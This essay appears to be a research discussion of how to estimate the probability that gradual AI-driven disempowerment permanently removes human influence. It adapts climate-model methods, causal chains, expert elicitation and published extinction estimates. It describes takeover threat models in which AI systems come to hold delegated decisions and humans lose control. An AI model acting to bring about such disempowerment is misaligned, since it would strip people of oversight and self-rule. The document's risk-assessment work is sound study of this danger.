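Climate researchers have spent decades combining several disciplines in one assessment. In the early 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus built a model called DICE, in which economic activity produces carbon dioxide, the gas warms the planet, and the warming damages the economy. Each discipline's results had to be in a form that the next could use. Models like this, called integrated assessment models, let governments estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does.

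The best-known weakness of climate-economy models is how they estimate economic damage from warming. In a 2016 version of DICE, one of these models, the damage is 0.236% of world output multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. This gives 2.1% of output at 3 degrees and only 8.5% at 6 degrees, though nobody has ever observed a modern economy at 6 degrees of warming. In 2013, the economist Robert Pindyck argued that modellers had essentially invented such formulas, and that the models' precision was misleading. The equivalent step in an assessment of agency would be estimating lost political influence from lost wages, for which there is even less evidence.

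The models also have to compare present harm with future harm. Economists usually discount future harm, counting it for less the later it occurs. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $138,000 today at a discount rate of 2% a year, and as about $7,600 at 5%. In 2021, the US government estimated the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $51. In 2023, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated it at $190, partly because it used a lower discount rate. Anyone who combined agency losses across generations would have to decide how much the influence of people born in 2100 matters compared with convenience now, and a single index would hide that decision in its formula.

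Climate researchers can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes and warming in degrees, and they have an agreed baseline, the average temperature from 1850 to 1900. Researchers on agency have no comparable units or baseline. If a single number was so contentious even in climate research, an index of human agency is a poor place to start. A causal diagram would be more useful at first, with a dashboard to track the quantities in it. If officials insisted on an index, researchers could publish versions calculated with different formulas and report which rankings changed.

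The shared storylines used in climate research would be easier to copy. Researchers agreed on five, called shared socioeconomic pathways, about how population, economies and politics might develop. Economists, energy modellers and people who study the effects of warming can all start from the same storyline, even if they never combine their results into one figure. Researchers on agency could do the same with the imaginary town, so that an economist, a political scientist and an anthropologist would at least be describing the same place. They might agree, for example, that by 2040 AI does half of the town's paid work, the state taxes the proceeds, and the council still holds elections.

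## Turning the findings into a probability

Researchers who agree on a storyline for the imaginary town can describe what might happen to its residents. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention will also want to know how likely a permanent loss of agency is. Assessors have to estimate that probability from judgements about events that have never happened.

### Why past cases are not enough

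Nobody can estimate the probability that humanity will permanently lose its influence to AI from past cases, the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires. Such a loss could happen only once, and nobody has seen a society in which AI does nearly all the work. Oil states and the Industrial Revolution provide evidence about individual steps toward such a loss, but both still needed many people.

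A long record without a disaster doesn't help much either. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has not happened in n years, its chance of happening next year is 1/(n+2). Two centuries of industrial growth without permanent disempowerment would give about 0.5%, while counting only the roughly four years since the release of ChatGPT would give 17%. The result depends almost entirely on which years resemble the future, and people disagree about that.

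A lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026) attributes economists' neglect of human extinction partly to their tools, which suit small changes and risks that have a price, but not enormous losses whose probability is uncertain.

### Scenarios and causal chains

One substitute for counting is a scenario, a detailed story about a possible future. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They range from stagnation to acceleration. Scenarios help governments prepare for several futures, but they do not show how likely each one is. Detail can mislead, because it makes a story more vivid but less probable. For example, mass unemployment followed by a cancelled election cannot be more likely than mass unemployment.

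An assessor can also divide the outcome into steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work by 2100. If it can, she gives a 70% chance that firms and governments will delegate most of their decisions. If they do, she gives a 40% chance that people will lose most of their influence, and if that happens, a 30% chance that they will never regain it. Multiplying the four figures gives about 5%.

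Each figure in this calculation takes the earlier steps into account, so the steps need not be independent. The calculation also makes explicit some assumptions that can go unstated in a story. For example, Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted, but here the assessor has to give that progress a probability.

The result is very sensitive to her figures, however. If she raised them all by ten percentage points, the answer would be 11%, and if she lowered them all by ten, it would be 1.8%. It also depends on the number of steps, since someone who never gives a step more than 90% will get at most 35% from ten steps, however strong the evidence. The 5% covers only one route to disempowerment, so she would have to add the probability of any others.

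*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* offers a single pathway of this kind. For more complicated cases, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) discusses Bayesian networks, diagrams that give each event a probability for every combination of its causes. Assessors have to write down and justify their starting probabilities, which helps them see where they disagree.

### How to question experts

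The figures in a chain usually have to come from specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking them. One widely used version is the IDEA protocol, whose four steps are investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the protocol to AI.

Suppose the organisers want to estimate the percentage of democracies in which voters would lose the power to change major policies within ten years of labour's share of income falling below 20%. Each expert first studies the question and the background material alone, then writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine security experts each gave four numbers per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. An expert on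 democracy might answer 20%, with a range of 10% to 40% and 80% confidence.

The organisers then share the answers and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree. They might discover, for example, that one of them counted only countries that had abolished elections. Each expert then makes a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates, often by taking the average or the median.

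An average gives a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the practice of weighting experts by performance to Roger Cooke's 1991 work. In Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

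With 20 test questions, a good expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert whose ranges contain 17 answers might score about 0.8, and one whose ranges contain only ten might score about 0.0001. The organisers multiply this by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone could capture every answer by always giving a range of 0% to 100%. Experts with very low calibration scores get no weight.

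For human agency, suitable test questions are hard to find. The organisers could ask how much tax revenue various countries collected from wages in 1995, but an expert who does well on that may be no better at predicting a society unlike any that has existed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge. The participants also worried that few people understand both AI and the area it might harm, and that elicitation takes a lot of work. One model of ransomware attacks required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

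*Scalable Delphi* examines whether AI language models could replace the experts. It cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, so a panel of 100 simulated experts could be little better than one.

### When losses come together

Suppose an economist, a political scientist and an anthropologist each estimate a 20% chance of a lasting loss of human influence in the sector they study. The chance of such a loss in all three sectors depends on how the losses are related.

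| Relationship between the losses | Loss in all three sectors | Loss in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| They share a cause | 5% | 35% |
| They always occur together | 20% | 20% |
| A loss in one sector always protects the other two | 0% | 60% |

In the row with a shared cause, AI has a 40% chance of becoming able to do nearly all work. If it does, each sector independently has a 50% chance of a lasting loss; otherwise none is at risk. In the last row, people who lose their economic influence always organise in time to defend their votes and their culture.

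Each sector has a 20% chance of being lost in every row, so all three specialists could be right and their estimates would still not show whether the chance of losing all three sectors was negligible or one in five. An assessor who thought that losing any one sector was enough would see a higher risk under independence than under perfect dependence.

To narrow the possibilities, the political scientist would also have to estimate how likely people are to lose their influence over the state if they have already lost it over the economy. That probability would be 20% if the losses were independent, 50% with the shared cause, and 100% if they always occurred together. The three-sector model of feedback gives a reason to expect more than 20%, but nobody has measured the links it depends on.

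### The level of agency and the chance of losing it for good

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis dated October 2026, uses H for people's current influence and Q for their chance of avoiding its permanent loss if a specified hazardous process, such as widespread delegation, takes place. The probability of permanent loss given that process is 1−Q.

A country could have a low H and a high Q. Suppose its government has delegated most decisions but still trains officials to do the work and can cancel its contracts at short notice. Its H might be 0.3 and its Q 0.95, leaving a 5% chance of permanent loss. Another country might have an H of 0.8 but a Q of 0.6 because it has closed the schools that trained its officials. Its chance of permanent loss would be 40%, although its people have more influence today. Both percentages assume that the hazardous process happens. If the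 second country had only a 50% chance of delegating so widely, its risk from that process would be 20%.

The analysis also divides the total probability of a permanent outcome into two parts, one with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one without. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a catastrophe, so an assessor who considered only wars, pandemics and infrastructure failures would miss it.

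The chance of recovering from a catastrophe, if one occurs, can be misleading by itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, made up of an 8% chance of a recoverable one and a 2% chance of an irreversible one. A new safety measure cuts these chances to 2% and 1%. The chance of recovery falls from 80% to 67%, even though the measure has halved the chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

The analysis gives no estimates of its own. It recommends first measuring narrower probabilities, such as how often people detect a dangerous change while they can still respond, and how often their response then succeeds. These are easier to study because researchers can observe successes and failures.

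### Published estimates

The best-known figures for gradual loss come from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024, he estimated a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and then die out, for example through pollution, resource depletion or war. The figures add up to 85% because he counts each possible extinction only once, as he explained in the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*.

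If humanity avoids the early disaster, the chance of gradual extinction therefore rises from 50% to about 77%, which is 50 out of the remaining 65 percentage points. Critch expected most of the gradual risk to arise between 2030 and 2040, and Kulveit and colleagues quote this part of his estimate. But he was estimating extinction, so a future in which people lived comfortably without any influence would belong to his other 15%.

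Wiblin reports that David Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance of a different outcome, "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. Another researcher who worked on the gradual disempowerment hypothesis says in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not", whether they happen suddenly or gradually. These are the personal judgements of people who already consider the danger serious, and they cannot be averaged into one figure because each describes a different event.

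Surveys reach more people but usually combine disempowerment with extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The answers don't show how much of the 5% was for disempowerment, or whether the respondents had a sudden or a gradual loss in mind.

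Wording also affected the answers. Other respondents in the same survey estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome. Their median was higher, at 10%, although one cause cannot be more likely to produce an outcome than all causes together.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is a more cautious source for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writing group included Kasirzadeh, as well as Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also included Tom Davidson, who doubts the economic part of the hypothesis, and Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that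 AI is better understood as a normal technology. Autor, Korinek and Dafoe were among the informal reviewers.

Bengio and colleagues classify risks to human autonomy as systemic, meaning the risks result from widespread use of AI. They define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires values that are really one's own and the ability and freedom to act on them. This is close to human agency, but their key findings are about individuals, not the influence of voters or workers. They cover effects on jobs and wages in a separate chapter.

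Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI can affect people's thinking, beliefs and decisions, but that the evidence is at an early stage. In one experiment, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a study of 666 people, heavy users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, though this does not show that the tools caused the difference. Bengio and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

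Bengio and colleagues, who seem to use Budzyń and colleagues' study of bowel examinations as one of their main examples, say detection fell by about 6%. It fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. The study's weaknesses matter more than this difference.

The executive summary gives no probability for a loss of autonomy and describes disagreements in words. It reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI eliminates, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. The chapter on work traces many of these disagreements to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people. On loss of control over AI systems, ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* describes experts' views as ranging from implausible to sufficiently likely.

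Identifying the assumption behind a disagreement shows anyone building a causal chain which step needs evidence. But "some" and "others" could mean two equal groups or a large majority and one dissenter. This vagueness probably made it easier for people with very different views to sign the same document.

### Would people notice, and would it be bad?

Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment concerns the last steps of the chain. A member of Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, wrote in an online discussion after the group's 2025 launch that people might well foresee the bad scenarios and prevent them, especially with help from advanced AI. The same person thought some colleagues were more worried.

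A critic replied that many people were not seeing the danger coming, including AI safety researchers who had trusted companies to put safety before competition. The critic also argued that foresight would not be enough, because the problem is a social dilemma in which competition rewards whoever delegates more to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that the loss of control may be too subtle for people to detect before they give up their authority.

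Another commenter on Critch's estimates was more hopeful, arguing that most economic and political power is held by people who would strongly oppose human extinction. On this view, the main obstacles are agreeing that the danger exists and what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would leave time to use it. This argument is strongest for extinction, because powerful people might not oppose a future in which everyone was comfortable and they kept their own influence.

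Dividing foresight into steps shows how people can accept some of these points and still disagree about the outcome. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people notice in time, a 50% chance that they then agree on a response, and a 50% chance that the response works. The chance of avoiding the loss is then only 20%. So someone who is confident that people will notice also needs a reason to think they can cooperate.

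The Forethought researcher also doubted that the likelier versions of gradual disempowerment would be especially bad rather than merely "alien". A medieval farmer might find a modern city alien, but its residents would not want to return to his village. The critic accepted that this could be a central disagreement but did not try to settle it. One possible answer is that permanently disempowered people, unlike the city's residents, could not change what they dislike, though this will not persuade someone who cares only about welfare.

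Delegation can also improve decisions. Collins has argued for giving more decisions to AI because research since the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical prediction has shown that statistical methods can outperform human judgement in some fields. But he worries that competition could push delegation so far that people no longer take part in decisions.

Multiplying probability by severity does not resolve the dispute. On a scale where extinction counts as 100, one assessor might give disempowerment a 50% chance and a severity of 10, and another a 5% chance and a severity of 100. Both get an expected loss of 5, but the first thinks a fairly mild outcome is as likely as not, while the second thinks a disaster is unlikely but possible. The severity score depends on a value judgement, as the weights in an index do.

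### Who answers, and what the answer changes

The choice of experts can affect an estimate more than the method does. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. But the Harvard question also added the word "unimpeded", had people choose a range instead of giving a number, and was asked more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable.

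Self-selection alone could produce a large gap. Suppose 100 experts in a field of 1,000 think there is a 50% chance of disempowerment, and the other 900 think the chance is 2%. The average across the field is 6.8%, but if 90% of the worried experts and 10% of the others answer a survey, the average answer will be 26%. Organisers can bias a panel in the opposite direction by recruiting people who work for AI companies and have a financial interest in reassuring the public.

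A random sample of AI researchers would be more representative of that profession, but few study how voters lose influence or how institutions recover. Another option is to ask specialists only about the steps they study, then bring them together to discuss how those steps affect one another. In that discussion, they would still be working outside their expertise.

Forecasts about society can also change what happens. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents its scenarios as possibilities people can work to avoid. Critch has said he is most motivated to increase the chance of survival, which he puts at 15%. If people heed such a warning and nothing terrible happens, the forecast may look wrong even if it was accurate when he made it. A forecast can also make itself more likely to come true by discouraging resistance.

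Suppose the chance of disempowerment is 30% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and they are equally likely to do either. The overall chance is then 20%. If publishing that figure alarms governments and makes them 80% likely to act, the chance falls to 14%, and the published figure is out of date. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by publishing the 30% and the 10% separately. A government could then see how much its own decision might matter.
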